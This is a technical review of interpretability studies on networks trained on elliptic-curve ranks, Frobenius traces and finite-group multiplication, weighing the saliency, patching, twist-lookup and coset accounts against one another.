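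A single sum can predict rank very well. Bujanović and colleagues took 2,511 curves of rank 0 or 1 with conductors between 40,000 and 45,000 and looked for the best cut-off on S(B). With primes below 3,200, the best cut-off classified 98.73 percent of the curves correctly (32 errors). With primes below 50,000, accuracy fell to 97.85 percent (54 errors).

More data gave a worse answer because of murmurations. Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee, Thomas Oliver and Alexey Pozdnyakov had discovered in 2022 that if one averages a_p over all curves of the same rank with similar conductors, the average oscillates as p grows. The averages for rank 0 and rank 1 swing in opposite directions, and the pattern depends mainly on p/N. Nina Zubrilina proved a formula for a closely related family of functions. For p below N/4, it gives an average of

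C₁√(p/N) − C₃ p/N

for sign +1 and the negative of this for sign −1, where C₁ and C₃ are positive constants. At first the traces therefore push the two ranks' sums apart, and later, when the averages change sign, they push them back together. In the data, the first peak came at B ≈ 0.08N.

### Saliency that changes during training

Bieri, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Murmurations, Mestre-Nagao sums, and convolutional neural networks for elliptic curves*, asked which of these two patterns a network uses. They trained convolutional networks, whose first layers apply the same small filters along the list of traces, to predict ranks from 0 to 3. They trained each one on curves from a single range of conductors. Some networks received the traces for primes up to 10,000, and others for all primes up to the top of the conductor range. The first column of percentages below was calculated for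 this report from their counts.

| Conductors | Always "rank 1" | Primes up to 10,000 | Primes up to the largest conductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 | 51.9% | 99.81% | (same) |
| 100,000 to 110,000 | 50.1% | 99.27% | 98.54% |
| 200,000 to 210,000 | 50.6% | 98.74% | 97.53% |
| 300,000 to 310,000 | 50.0% | 98.34% | 96.63% |

As with the single sum, extra primes lowered the accuracy.

For each test curve, they computed the signed saliency of every normalised trace for the predicted rank's score. They then averaged over the curves with the same predicted rank, which gave one value for each prime. They call the plot of these values a saliency curve, and they drew it after every epoch (here, ten training steps).

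In the early epochs, the saliency curves for ranks 0 and 1 oscillated like murmurations. For conductors up to 10,000, the oscillation later faded, and the rank 0 curve came to emphasise small primes, much as Mestre–Nagao weights do. The rank 2 curve had a similar shape but the opposite sign. For conductors near 300,000, with primes up to 310,000, the oscillation in the rank 1 curve lasted to the end of training. No murmuration pattern was visible when the networks for these larger conductors received only primes up to 10,000. This is expected, because p/N then stays below about 0.03, which is too short a range for an oscillation.

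### Why early saliency copies the class averages

Bieri and colleagues explain the early pattern with a short argument about gradient descent. Suppose that the network is still nearly linear, so that its score for rank v is

S_v(x) = b_v + Σ w_p x_p,

where x_p is the normalised trace and the weights w_p, which belong to rank v, start near zero. The saliency of x_p is then simply w_p. For the usual classification loss, the derivative with respect to S_v on one curve is P_v − 1 if the curve has rank v and P_v if it doesn't, where P_v is the probability that the network assigns to rank v. By the chain rule, a training step changes w_p in proportion to

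Σ x_p(E) · (1 if E has rank v, otherwise 0, minus P_v), over all curves E.

While the weights are tiny, P_v is almost the same for every curve. Once the constants b_v have adjusted, it is about n_v/n, the share of curves that have rank v. The sum then becomes

n_v · (average of x_p over rank v − average of x_p over all curves).

When the data contain only ranks 0 and 1, the bracket for rank 1 equals n₀/n × (rank 1 average − rank 0 average). The difference in parentheses, plotted against p, is the murmuration curve.

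For conductors from 100,000 to 110,000, the early saliency curve for rank 1 clearly matched the murmuration curve after rescaling and smoothing. The match confirms the argument's account of early training. As attribution, though, it adds nothing beyond what averaging the traces without a network would show. It also does little to explain how the trained network reaches 99 percent accuracy. In the earliest epochs, the network still assigned every elliptic curve the same rank.

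### Three checks on the saliency curves

Reading saliencies as weights makes sense only if the network behaves like a weighted sum. Bieri and colleagues tested this on 1,000 curves by computing

residual = S(x) − S(0) − Σ w_p(x) x_p,

where S is the score of the predicted rank and w_p(x) is its saliency at x. In the first three epochs, the median residual was at most 2.4 percent of the gap between the highest and lowest scores, and the linear formula picked the same rank as the network for every curve.

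The formula does worse when its residual is measured against the change S(x) − S(0), which it is supposed to explain. The median residual ranged from about 0.3 to 1.0 of that change over training, and at 1.0 the error is as large as the change itself. The gap between scores is a lenient standard early on, because the constants alone can create a large gap between a common rank and a rare one. The agreement on every curve is also easy to achieve while the network gives only one or two different answers. They conclude that the linear reading suits only the early epochs. The resemblance to Mestre–Nagao weights appears later, when adding up saliency times trace no longer reproduces the network's score.

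The group of curves with a given predicted rank changes as the network improves, so averaging over that group could change the shape of a saliency curve even if the derivatives stayed the same. As a second check, they therefore repeated the calculation with curves grouped by true rank, using the same 3,000 curves at every epoch. The comparison with the murmuration curve uses this version, so changes in group membership can't explain that match.

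For the third check, they made 500,000 artificial sequences by drawing each trace independently from the general distribution of traces. They gave these to the network trained on conductors up to 10,000, grouped them by predicted rank and averaged the traces in each group. The averages separated much as they did for real curves.

The test on artificial traces is better evidence about the network than the saliency curves are. The artificial traces are independent of one another, so any difference between the groups must come from how the network sorts them. The test also involves large changes in the input, where a derivative can mislead. But any rule that favours rank 0 when the traces are high would separate the groups, and the test can't easily distinguish one set of decaying weights from another.

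### Fifty transformers

Konda (2026) makes a more specific claim in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*. Konda trained 50 small transformers to distinguish rank 0 from rank 1 curves, using 62,298 curves with conductors up to 10,000. The inputs were the first 128 normalised traces, including those with composite index, such as a₆ = a₂a₃. The networks correctly classified 98.7 percent of rank 0 curves and 99.5 percent of rank 1 curves.

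On average, two of the networks gave the same answer for 99.2 percent of the test curves, and Konda concludes that all 50 compute effectively the same function. High accuracy accounts for most of this agreement. Two networks that are each wrong on 0.9 percent of curves, independently of each other, would agree on 98.2 percent. The observed figure implies that two networks share about half of their errors, so they do have something in common beyond being right. (This is a new calculation from the published averages.)

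Overlap between the training and test sets could have explained the accuracy. Different curves can have identical traces and the same rank, and 60.4 percent of the test curves had such a duplicate in the training set. Another 23.5 percent had no duplicate but appeared to have a quadratic twist there, a related curve whose traces are the same up to sign. One representative network scored 99.7 percent on the curves with duplicates and 98.9 percent on both the curves with only apparent twists and the remaining 16.1 percent, so memorized duplicates add less than a percentage point to its accuracy. A program that looked up a test curve's twists and copied their most common rank was right only 50.4 percent of the time.

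### Attention and patching disagree

In a transformer, each position collects information from the others through attention, which gives every position a share of the total. Konda's network reads its answer from one extra position, so the shares that this position gives to the traces seem to provide an attribution directly. Each layer has several heads, each with its own set of shares. In the first layer, 198 of the 200 heads across the 50 networks gave more attention to prime positions than to composite ones, which makes sense because the traces at primes determine all the others.

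Activation patching ranked the individual primes differently. Konda took 200 pairs, each with a rank 0 curve as the clean input and a rank 1 curve as the corrupted one, and patched one position at a time in the representative network.

| Trace | Normalised patching effect | Attention in one first-layer head |
|---|---|---|
| a₃₁ | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| a₁₃ | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| a₁₉ | 0.022 | 0.029 |
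| a₇ | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| a₁₁ | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

The trace a₁₁ receives the most attention, but its effect is not among the ten largest. The largest effect belongs to a₃₁, which receives almost no attention. Konda rightly takes this as a warning against using attention as an explanation.

The patching results also fit poorly with a Mestre–Nagao sum. In the network's units, that sum gives the trace at p a weight proportional to log p / √p, which is 0.72 for 11 and 0.62 for 31. Patching a₁₁ should therefore have slightly more effect than patching a₃₁, but its measured effect is less than a third of that for a₃₁.

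The discrepancy may be partly noise, though. By Zubrilina's formula, the average gap between the ranks in one normalised trace is only about 0.07 or 0.08 for a conductor of 5,000. A normalised trace has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so an average over 200 pairs has a standard error of 0.05. The order of individual primes may depend largely on which curves happened to be in the pairs, and Konda gives no error bars. Patching a₁₁ alone also leaves a₂₂, a₃₃ and other composite traces unchanged, so the network can still find the old value there. (Both calculations here are new.)

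### Twenty neurons and two ways to read them

Next, Konda split the difference between the two logits into contributions from each part of the network. The largest came from the 512 neurons in the second layer's feed-forward block. To find the neurons that best separate the ranks, Konda scored each one by

F = |average activation on rank 0 − average activation on rank 1| / √((σ₀² + σ₁²)/2),

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of the activation within each rank. A new linear probe trained on the 20 best neurons separated the ranks with an AUROC of 0.992. Using more neurons hardly improved it.

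The network has its own fixed weight for each neuron, and using those weights instead of the probe's, Konda obtained an AUROC of only 0.956. Konda's summary attributes both this figure and the probe's 0.992 to the same neurons. But according to the method section, Konda chose the neurons for the 0.956 figure by the size of the network's own weights, and none of the ten neurons with the largest weights is in the set used for the probe. If the two sets differ, the gap between the figures reflects a change of neurons as well as a change of weights.

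Either way, the 20 neurons don't fully explain the network, whose AUROC is at least 0.999 on each of the three groups of test curves.

Of the 20 neurons, 17 are more active on rank 0 curves and 3 on rank 1 curves, but the weights of those 3 still push the answer slightly towards rank 0. Together, the 20 neurons add an average of 9.71 to the logit difference in favour of rank 0 on rank 0 curves, and 1.19 on rank 1 curves. Konda concludes that the network signals rank 1 by the lack of a push towards rank 0. Since even 1.19 favours rank 0, something outside the 20 neurons must outweigh it when the network answers "rank 1".

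### Does neuron N99 compute a Mestre–Nagao sum?

The claim in Konda's title rests mainly on neuron N99. Konda fitted its input, before negative values are set to zero, as a weighted sum of the 31 traces at primes below 128, and the fit explained 89 percent of the variance. The fitted weights had a Spearman correlation of 0.997 with log p / p and a Pearson correlation of 0.952. Two more of the five best rank 0 neurons had similarly high Spearman correlations, but the other two had only 0.59 and 0.65.

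Spearman correlation compares only the order of the values. Over these primes, log p / p decreases with p, except that it is slightly higher at 3 than at 2. Every weighting that decreases with p therefore has the same Spearman correlation with it, 1 − 12/(31 · 960), or 0.9996. The reported 0.997 shows that N99's weights decrease with p almost without exception, but not that they follow log p / p in particular.

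Pearson correlation also depends on the shape of the decline. The table compares N99 with three other weightings. All the figures except N99's are new calculations.

| Weight on a_p | Spearman correlation with log p / p | Pearson correlation with log p / p |
|---|---|---|
| N99, fitted by Konda | 0.997 | 0.952 |
| 1/p | 0.9996 | 0.881 |
| 1/√p | 0.9996 | 0.968 |
| e^(−2πp/100) | 0.9996 | 0.995 |

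The reported figures rule out weights of exactly 1/p for N99, because those would have a Pearson correlation of 0.881 with log p / p. But 1/√p resembles log p / p more closely than N99's weights do, and the reported figures allow those weights a Pearson correlation of up to 0.998 with 1/√p. One more calculation with the fitted weights would give the actual correlation.

The simplest alternative is a 1/√p weighting. The network receives a_p/(2√p), whereas Konda fitted weights to a_p itself, so a neuron that added up its 31 prime inputs with equal weight would have fitted weights proportional to 1/√p. If a neuron instead weights each input by the difference between the rank averages, as happens early in training, Zubrilina's formula gives fitted weights of the form A/√p − C for conductors above about 500. Subtracting a constant doesn't affect a correlation, so the correlation is again 0.968.

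Comparing the weights in the network's own units would be a sharper test. In those units, the Mestre–Nagao weights are proportional to log p / √p, which rises until p = 7 and then falls slowly, so a steadily decreasing weighting has a Spearman correlation of only 0.89 with them. The Mestre–Nagao account predicts that N99 responds about 50 percent more strongly to the input for 7 than to the input for 2, whereas equal weighting predicts the same response to both.

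### An exact rule with similar weights

The last row of the table comes from an exact rule. If a curve has sign −1, as every curve of rank 1 does, the symmetry of its L-function implies that

a₁e^(−2π/√N) + a₂e^(−4π/√N) + a₃e^(−6π/√N) + … = 0.

For rank 0 there is no such cancellation in general. The curve y² = x³ − 16x + 16 has N = 37, and its traces begin 1, −2, −3, 2, −2, 6, −1. The sum begins

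0.3560 − 0.2534 − 0.1353 + 0.0321 − 0.0114 + 0.0122 − 0.0007 + …

and the remaining terms bring it to zero. For conductors up to 10,000, the weight on the 128th trace is below 0.0004, so Konda's inputs contain nearly the whole sum. Anyone who knew N could use it to tell rank 0 from rank 1 almost every time. The network doesn't receive N, so it could only approximate the rule, perhaps with the help of what the traces reveal about the bad primes.

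A network that approximated this rule would have weights at the primes that resemble Mestre–Nagao weights. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of weights is 0.995 at N = 10,000 and 0.98 at N = 5,000. Some of the other evidence fits this rule at least as well as it fits the Mestre–Nagao heuristic. The traces a₉, a₂₅ and a₂₆ were among the ten traces with the largest patching effects, although the Mestre–Nagao sum uses only primes. For rank 0 curves, a linear probe on the network's final activations also explained 94 percent of the variance in log L(E, 1). The standard formula for L(E, 1) uses the same exponentials as the rule, with a_n divided by n. However, the network may not use the information that the probe reads.

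Fitting N99 separately on curves with small and large conductors could separate the two accounts by showing whether its weights change with the conductor N. The exponentials depend on N, but the Mestre–Nagao weights don't. The exact rule weights a₃₁ about 0.16 times as much as a₂ at N = 10,000, and only 0.003 times as much at N = 1,000. For log p / p, the ratio is always 0.32.

### More accurate than the heuristic

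Konda gives an AUROC of 0.95 for the Mestre–Nagao sum and 0.93 for a sum with weights 1/n over all 128 traces. The sum thus puts about 1 pair of curves in 20 in the wrong order, and the network at most 1 in 1,000. The network can't be relying on the sum alone, because turning a score into a probability or applying a threshold never improves its AUROC. (Konda credits the 0.95 to Bieri and colleagues, whose September 2026 version reports no AUROC, so it may not refer to the 31 primes used here.)

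Konda attributes the network's advantage to its many similar detectors, which together outperform any one sum. But Konda also describes the neurons as approximately scaled copies of a single sum, and exact copies would add no information. The improvement from 0.95 to 0.999 must therefore come from differences between the neurons and the sum, or from other parts of the network. One possible source is information about the conductor, since Bujanović and colleagues point out that the best cut-off on the sum depends on it.

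The paper's only single-neuron ablation doesn't test the claim. Konda removed N405, one of the three neurons that are more active on rank 1 curves, and the average logit difference changed by 0.026 on the curves where N405 had been active. By comparison, the 20 neurons' combined contribution differs by about 8.5 between the two ranks. Konda reports no ablation of N99 or of all 20 neurons at once, so the network might classify curves just as well without them.

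## Traces of elliptic curves: a lookup table that beats the networks

The rank networks used a curve's traces to predict a property of the whole curve. Other networks predict one trace from the rest. Their suspected shortcut comes from the dataset rather than from a feature of any single input, such as parity or writhe. Many test curves have close relatives among the training curves.

### Filling in a missing trace

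In *Learning Euler Factors of Elliptic Curves*, Babei, Charton and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict a curve's trace at one of the 25 primes below 100 from its traces at the other 24. Anyone who has the curve's equation can find the missing trace by counting solutions, but the transformer receives only the other 24 traces, each written as a sign followed by a size.

The curves came from *Frobenious traces for a set of isogeny classes of elliptic curves* (2025), a file of curves with conductors below one million. An isogeny class is a set of curves with identical traces, and the file contains one curve from each class, so no two curves in it have the same traces. In the talk *From Explicit Algorithm Extraction to Sparse Search*, Huang (2026), one of the transformer researchers, says that most experiments used two million training curves and 10,000 test curves.

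Banwait, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Decision trees, Frobenius traces, and Weierstrass coefficients of elliptic curves* that an algorithm based on the symmetry of the L-function can recover a₂ from enough other traces. But the traces at primes below 100 are usually too few. The exact rule from the previous section gives aₙ a weight of e^(−2πn/√N). For a conductor N near one million, this weight is still 0.53 at n = 100 and falls below 0.01 only at about n = 733.

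The transformers nevertheless did well. Their scores are Matthews correlations between predicted and true classes, which are 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses unrelated to the truth. The scores were 0.58 for the trace at 2, 0.52 at 3 and 0.51 at 97 (0.47 in the preprint). The trace at 97 has 39 possible values, from −19 to 19. Huang puts the accuracy there at about 50 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for random guessing, and says the main difficulty was getting the sign right.

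An accuracy of 50 percent is close to what a predictor would achieve if it always got the absolute value right and guessed the sign at random. The transformer's answers sometimes had the wrong parity, so it did not always get the absolute value right. Still, the comparison helps explain what Babei, Charton and colleagues found when they also checked whether the predicted trace at 97 left the right remainder on division by small numbers.

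| What the prediction must get right | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|
| Exact trace | 0.47 |
| Remainder modulo 2 | 0.80 |
| Remainder modulo 3 | 0.47 |
| Remainder modulo 4 | 0.65 |

They took the high score modulo 2 as strong evidence that the transformer first works out whether the trace is even or odd. But sign errors alone would produce the same ordering of scores, because a number and its negative always agree modulo 2, agree modulo 4 if the number is even, and agree modulo 3 only if it is a multiple of 3. They also found that the transformer's internal representations of even and odd numbers formed separate clusters. This suggests that it distinguishes even from odd inputs, but not that it computes the parity of its answer as a separate step.

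### Curves that differ only in sign

Huang's talk offers another explanation, which came out of discussions with other number theorists: the transformer may have memorized quadratic twists. The quadratic twist of y² = x³ + ax + b by a whole number d is the curve

dy² = x³ + ax + b.

Suppose p is an odd prime where both curves have good reduction, and consider the values of x for which the right-hand side is not zero modulo p. For each of these, the original equation has two solutions for y if the right-hand side is a square modulo p, and none otherwise. The twisted equation has solutions for the same values of x if d is a square modulo p, and for exactly the others if d is not. In the second case, the number of points changes from p + 1 − aₚ to p + 1 + aₚ, so the trace changes sign. Whether the sign changes depends only on d and p, not on the curve.

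A curve and all its twists form a twist class. Twists of the same curve are common in the file. By a rough count, a curve of conductor 11 has about 200 twists with conductors below one million.

A small example shows how a related curve in the training set reveals the answer. Curve A has the traces of a curve of conductor 11, and B and C are invented.

| Curve | a₃ | a₅ | a₇ | a₁₁ | a₁₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
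| A (training) | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| B (training) | 2 | −3 | 1 | 4 | −5 |
| C (training) | −2 | −3 | −1 | −4 | −5 |
| T (test) | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | ? |

The known traces of T have the same absolute values as those of A, so T is probably a twist of A and its missing trace is probably 4 or −4. The traces of A and T have opposite signs at 3, 7 and 11 but the same sign at 5. The same is true of B and C, which suggests that both pairs involve the same d. Since B and C have the same sign at 13, A and T should too, which makes the missing trace 4. This is correct for the twist of A by −1. The method needs only a table of training curves, not a formula for traces.

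### The lookup algorithm

Konda based the twist check for rank prediction, where relatives in the training set hardly mattered, on work by Babei, Shah and Kebe from May 2026. These three researchers had turned the reasoning above into a program. It uses a label called a twist hash, which is the same for all curves in a twist class, and predicts aₚ in four steps:

1. For every pair of training curves in the same twist class, record the pattern of sign changes at the other 24 primes, together with the sign change at p.
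2. Find the training curves in the test curve's class. If there are none, draw a value at random from the distribution of aₚ in the training set.
3. For each relative found, compare its signs with those of the test curve and look up the resulting pattern in the record. Every recorded pair with the same pattern votes for the relative's trace at p, with its sign changed if the pair's sign changed there.
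4. Answer with the value that has the most votes. If no pattern matched, draw at random from the relatives' traces.

The program scored higher than the transformers at all three primes.

| Trace to predict | Transformer | Lookup by twist hash | Lookup by trace sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₂ | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| a₃ | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| a₉₇ | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Nearly all the lookup table's errors came from random guesses. At the prime 97, it had to guess for 2,141 of the 10,000 test curves, and its Matthews correlation on the rest was 0.998. Its scores were lower at 2 and 3, probably because it had too few related curves to look up. Twisting a curve often gives it bad reduction at a small prime, and the experiments for each prime include only curves with good reduction there.

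### Grouping curves by trace sizes

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformers, because their input did not include the twist hash. In a second experiment, the three researchers replaced the hash with the sizes of the traces at the eight largest primes below 100, a key that can be computed from traces alone. The results, in the last column of the table, are almost the same.

The adjusted Rand index measures how well such keys recover the true twist classes. It is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree only by chance. The index peaked near 0.85 for keys made from the largest primes but levelled off near 0.28 for keys made from the smallest. One reason is that traces at small primes have few possible absolute values. The eight smallest primes allow about 1.6 million combinations, fewer than the number of curves, while the eight largest allow about 11 billion.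 Another reason is that twisting can turn a good prime bad, which makes the trace there 0, and this happens more often at small primes.

The two versions of the program disagreed, meaning that exactly one was right, on 10.6 percent of test curves at 2, 9.7 percent at 3 and 2.0 percent at 97. These rates are weak evidence about the quality of the key, because each version makes its own random guesses. At 2, the first version guessed for 3,177 curves and was right on about 23 percent of them. If the second guessed for the same curves with the same success rate, chance alone would produce about 1,100 disagreements, close to the 1,059 observed.

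The published description of the key is unclear about whether the key for predicting a₉₇ includes the size of a₉₇. Taken literally, it does, which would reveal most of the answer. But the result doesn't depend on this, because the scores are 0.68, 0.65 and 0.79 for the primes 2, 3 and 53, which are not in the key.

### Did the transformers use the relatives?

Looking up related curves in the training set is enough to score higher than the transformers, but this doesn't show that the transformers used those curves. The three researchers say this remains an open question, so they tested the original transformers separately on curves whose twist class did not appear in the training set.

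| Trace to predict | Test curves without relatives | Exact trace, all test curves | Exact trace, no relatives | Parity, no relatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₂ | 2,904 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| a₃ | 3,293 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| a₉₇ | 2,031 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.29 |

On curves without relatives in the file, the transformers lost most of their ability to predict the exact trace. This is the best evidence that they depended on twists, but conductor size is a confounding factor. Twisting a curve at good primes multiplies its conductor by at least nine, so curves without relatives in the file tend to have large conductors. Babei, Charton and colleagues had found that parity was harder to predict in their highest range of conductors. Comparing curves with and without relatives at similar conductors would show how much of the drop is due to conductor size.

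The twist explanation also fits an earlier result. Babei, Charton and colleagues had expected small primes to be the most informative, but transformers retrained to predict the parity of a₉₇ scored 0.83 without the primes 2, 3 and 5, and 0.77 without 79, 83 and 89. Large primes should matter more if the network has to recognize a curve's twist class, because they identify that class much better than small primes do.

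The saliency results were less consistent. In an ordinary feed-forward network that received each possible trace value as a separate input, small primes had little influence on the predicted parity of a₉₇. In another that received the trace at each prime q as a single number divided by √q, small and middle primes had the highest saliency. The first network was 87 percent accurate and the second 86 percent, though the second used a balanced dataset with a narrower range of conductors. The saliencies may therefore depend more on the encoding than on the arithmetic.

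Decision trees, which sort examples by a series of thresholds on single inputs, did much worse. Banwait and colleagues trained trees to predict the parity of a₂ from the other traces below 100. The trees were right only 51 percent of the time, which is close to chance because even and odd values were about equally common. The dataset was smaller, with conductors up to 100,000. Trees are also poorly suited to finding twists, because a threshold on a signed trace separates a curve from a twist whose trace has the opposite sign.

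### What remains without twists

The transformers' parity scores of about 0.3 to 0.4 on curves without relatives are well above chance. The three researchers conclude that the transformers learned something beyond twist classes. This could be new arithmetic or a second shortcut.

At a good odd prime p, the trace is even exactly when x³ + ax + b has a root modulo p. If the cubic has a rational root, every such trace is even, so a network can use a simple rule that works without any related curves: predict "even" when all the other traces are even. Two curves also have the same parities at all primes good for both if their cubics define the same number field, even if the curves are not twists of each other. A network could therefore memorize parity patterns and apply them to a new twist class. Repeated patterns are common. When Babei, Charton and colleagues reduced the traces to parities and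 removed duplicates, the 732,205 curves in the a₂ experiment yielded 292,107 distinct examples, although twists account for some of the repetition.

The researchers compared the transformers only with random draws from the training distribution, so their test could not detect this kind of shortcut. A lookup by parity pattern, restricted to curves from other twist classes, would be a stronger baseline.

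To help future work avoid the original problem, the three researchers released a dataset of curves with conductors below ten million, with exactly one curve from each twist class. They sorted the curves by conductor and kept the first from each class, recording its conductor, its twist hash and its traces at the 1,229 primes below 10,000. They do not report training a network on the dataset.

A low score on the new dataset would be hard to interpret by itself, because the dataset also changes the mix of conductors. A more direct test would keep the old test curves and train two transformers on equally many curves. The first training set would exclude twists of the test curves, and the second would exclude the same number of unrelated curves with similar conductors. If only the first transformer's score collapsed, the original success depended on twists.

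## Multiplication in finite groups: rival accounts of the same network

Nobody has established whether the trace-predicting transformers used related curves. Group multiplication allows a much stricter test, because it is easy to compute, so researchers know the right answer for every input, and the networks are small enough to inspect weight by weight. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls algebra a cleaner setting for research than language-model behaviours such as refusing a request, which have no single right answer. Even so, two teams that studied the same kind of network published conflicting accounts of it.

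### Groups, cosets and representations

A group is a set with an associative way of multiplying its elements. One element, the identity, leaves every other unchanged, and every element has an inverse. The hours on a clock form a group in which "multiplying" means adding. In the symmetric group S₃, whose elements rearrange three objects, xy means "first y, then x". If y swaps 2 and 3 and x swaps 1 and 2, then xy sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Reversing the order gives yx, which sends 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2.

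A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one, such as the identity and x, which both leave 3 in place. Multiplying every element of a subgroup by the same element gives a coset. For example, multiplying the identity and x by y on the left gives the coset containing y and yx, which both send 3 to 2. The three left cosets group the six rearrangements by where they send 3. Multiplying on the right instead groups them by which object they send to 3.

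As in the Kronecker case, a representation ρ turns multiplication in the group into matrix multiplication. One representation of S₃ uses the 2 × 2 matrices that rotate or reflect an equilateral triangle with the three objects at its corners. Only the identity of these matrices has trace 2, so the trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹ is 2 exactly when c = ab.

### Addition as rotation

The first detailed account concerned addition modulo 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 pairs of numbers. The network soon memorized these pairs but did badly on the rest for about 10,000 passes through the training data. Then its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100 percent, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

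According to Nanda and colleagues, the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. It works with sines and cosines, so it needs the identities

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.

On a clock, where each hour is 30°, adding 9 and 5 means adding the angles A = 270° and B = 150°. Then cos(A + B) = 0 · (−0.866) − (−1) · 0.5 = 0.5, and sin(A + B) = (−1) · (−0.866) + 0 · 0.5 = 0.866. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network then scores each possible answer, with angle C, by cos(A + B − C). The score is 1 for 2 o'clock, 0.87 for 1 and 3 o'clock, and −1 for 8 o'clock.

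With 113 numbers, one such wave would score the right answer only 0.0015 higher than the next-best answer. The network adds five waves, whose angles turn by 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a full circle for each step of 1. If the waves had equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and no other answer would score more than 2.6 (a new calculation).

These five waves explained 95 percent of the variance in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did not. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70 percent. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten hidden-layer directions that carry the five sines and cosines, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than giving all answers equal probability.

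They also measured how well the network did earlier in training when restricted to these five frequencies. The rotation algorithm developed gradually, well before test accuracy jumped. The jump came as a penalty on large weights removed the memorized answers. Barez and colleagues still regard grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely.

### Permutations: the account by representations

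In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) noticed that each frequency corresponds to an irreducible representation of the group of numbers modulo 113, which represents the numbers as rotation matrices. The trigonometric identities are therefore a case of matrix multiplication, which suggested an algorithm for every finite group. A network would turn a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiply them, and score each answer c by the trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹.

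They looked for this algorithm in a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, trained on S₅, the 120 permutations of five objects. The traces of two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits. The sign representation is 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest, and the standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. The input weights used only 17 of a possible 120 independent directions, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of the standard matrices.

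The ablations also fitted this account. Removing the part of the hidden layer that corresponds to the standard matrix ρ(ab) raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, while removing the parts that correspond to ρ(a) and ρ(b) made no difference. However, Chughtai and colleagues didn't fully explain how the neurons multiply two matrices when each neuron can only add its inputs and replace a negative total with zero.

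### The account by cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 128 networks for S₅ and 100 for S₆. They plotted the neurons' inputs and found that almost every neuron's input took only a few values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

In this account, each neuron checks whether the product xy sends a particular object i to a particular place j. Suppose y sends i to place m, and x sends m′ to j. Then xy sends i to j exactly when m = m′. The neuron assigns each place a value v, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and outputs v(m′) − v(m) if this is positive and zero otherwise. A positive output means that xy doesn't send i to j, so the neuron lowers the logit of every permutation that does. Another neuron with the signs reversed covers negative differences. Together, the neurons for all 25 choices of i and j rule out every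 wrong permutation.

Removing all the neurons whose inputs did not follow cosets left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. Stander and colleagues also found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except for the 1 × 1 matrices of the sign representation. The output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation was about zero for neurons with different subgroups of the same kind, such as the subgroup that fixes object 1 and the one that fixes object 2, although such neurons often belong to the same representation.

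The logits can't show which account is correct. For the standard representation, the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹) is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1. A network that counts these matches, which are shared cosets, therefore produces the same pattern of logits as one that multiplies matrices and takes a trace. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this link.

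### Interventions that also fit another algorithm

Stander and colleagues tested their account further by altering the trained networks, and the results matched its predictions. For example, the two terms in v(m′) − v(m) should still cancel when m = m′ if both signs change, but not if only one does.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then made the same changes to networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group, so these networks can't be using the coset algorithm.

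| Change to the network | Accuracy, S₅ | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Output the absolute value of the total | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with average 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with average −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

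Every change had an effect in the same direction in both groups. Using absolute values reduced the loss in both, an effect Stander and colleagues had cited as evidence against the representation account. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them supports it only weakly, because networks that use a different algorithm pass them too. Similarly, Chughtai and colleagues' ablations show that the network needs information about ab in a certain form, but it could have produced that information without multiplying matrices.

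### A more complete account

Wu and colleagues found that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly. In all 100 of their S₅ networks, the neurons followed cosets and each belonged to a single representation. The earlier accounts did not explain how the neurons fit together. In the networks Wu and colleagues could explain, a complete circuit has a neuron for every pair (i, j), these neurons all use the same values v, and each neuron's output weights match its input weights.

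For the standard representation, their formula simplifies to a short rule (the simplification is new here). Apart from a constant and an overall scale, the logit of a candidate answer z is minus the penalty

Σ max(0, v(x⁻¹z(i)) − v(y(i))),

where i runs over the five objects and x⁻¹ undoes x. If z = xy, then x⁻¹z = y and every term is zero. For any other z, both x⁻¹z(i) and y(i) still run through all five places, so the differences add up to zero. If the five values are distinct, some differences aren't zero, so at least one must be positive. Every wrong answer therefore has a positive penalty. In the S₃ example above, with values 1, 0 and −1, the identity has penalty 2 and xy has penalty 0.

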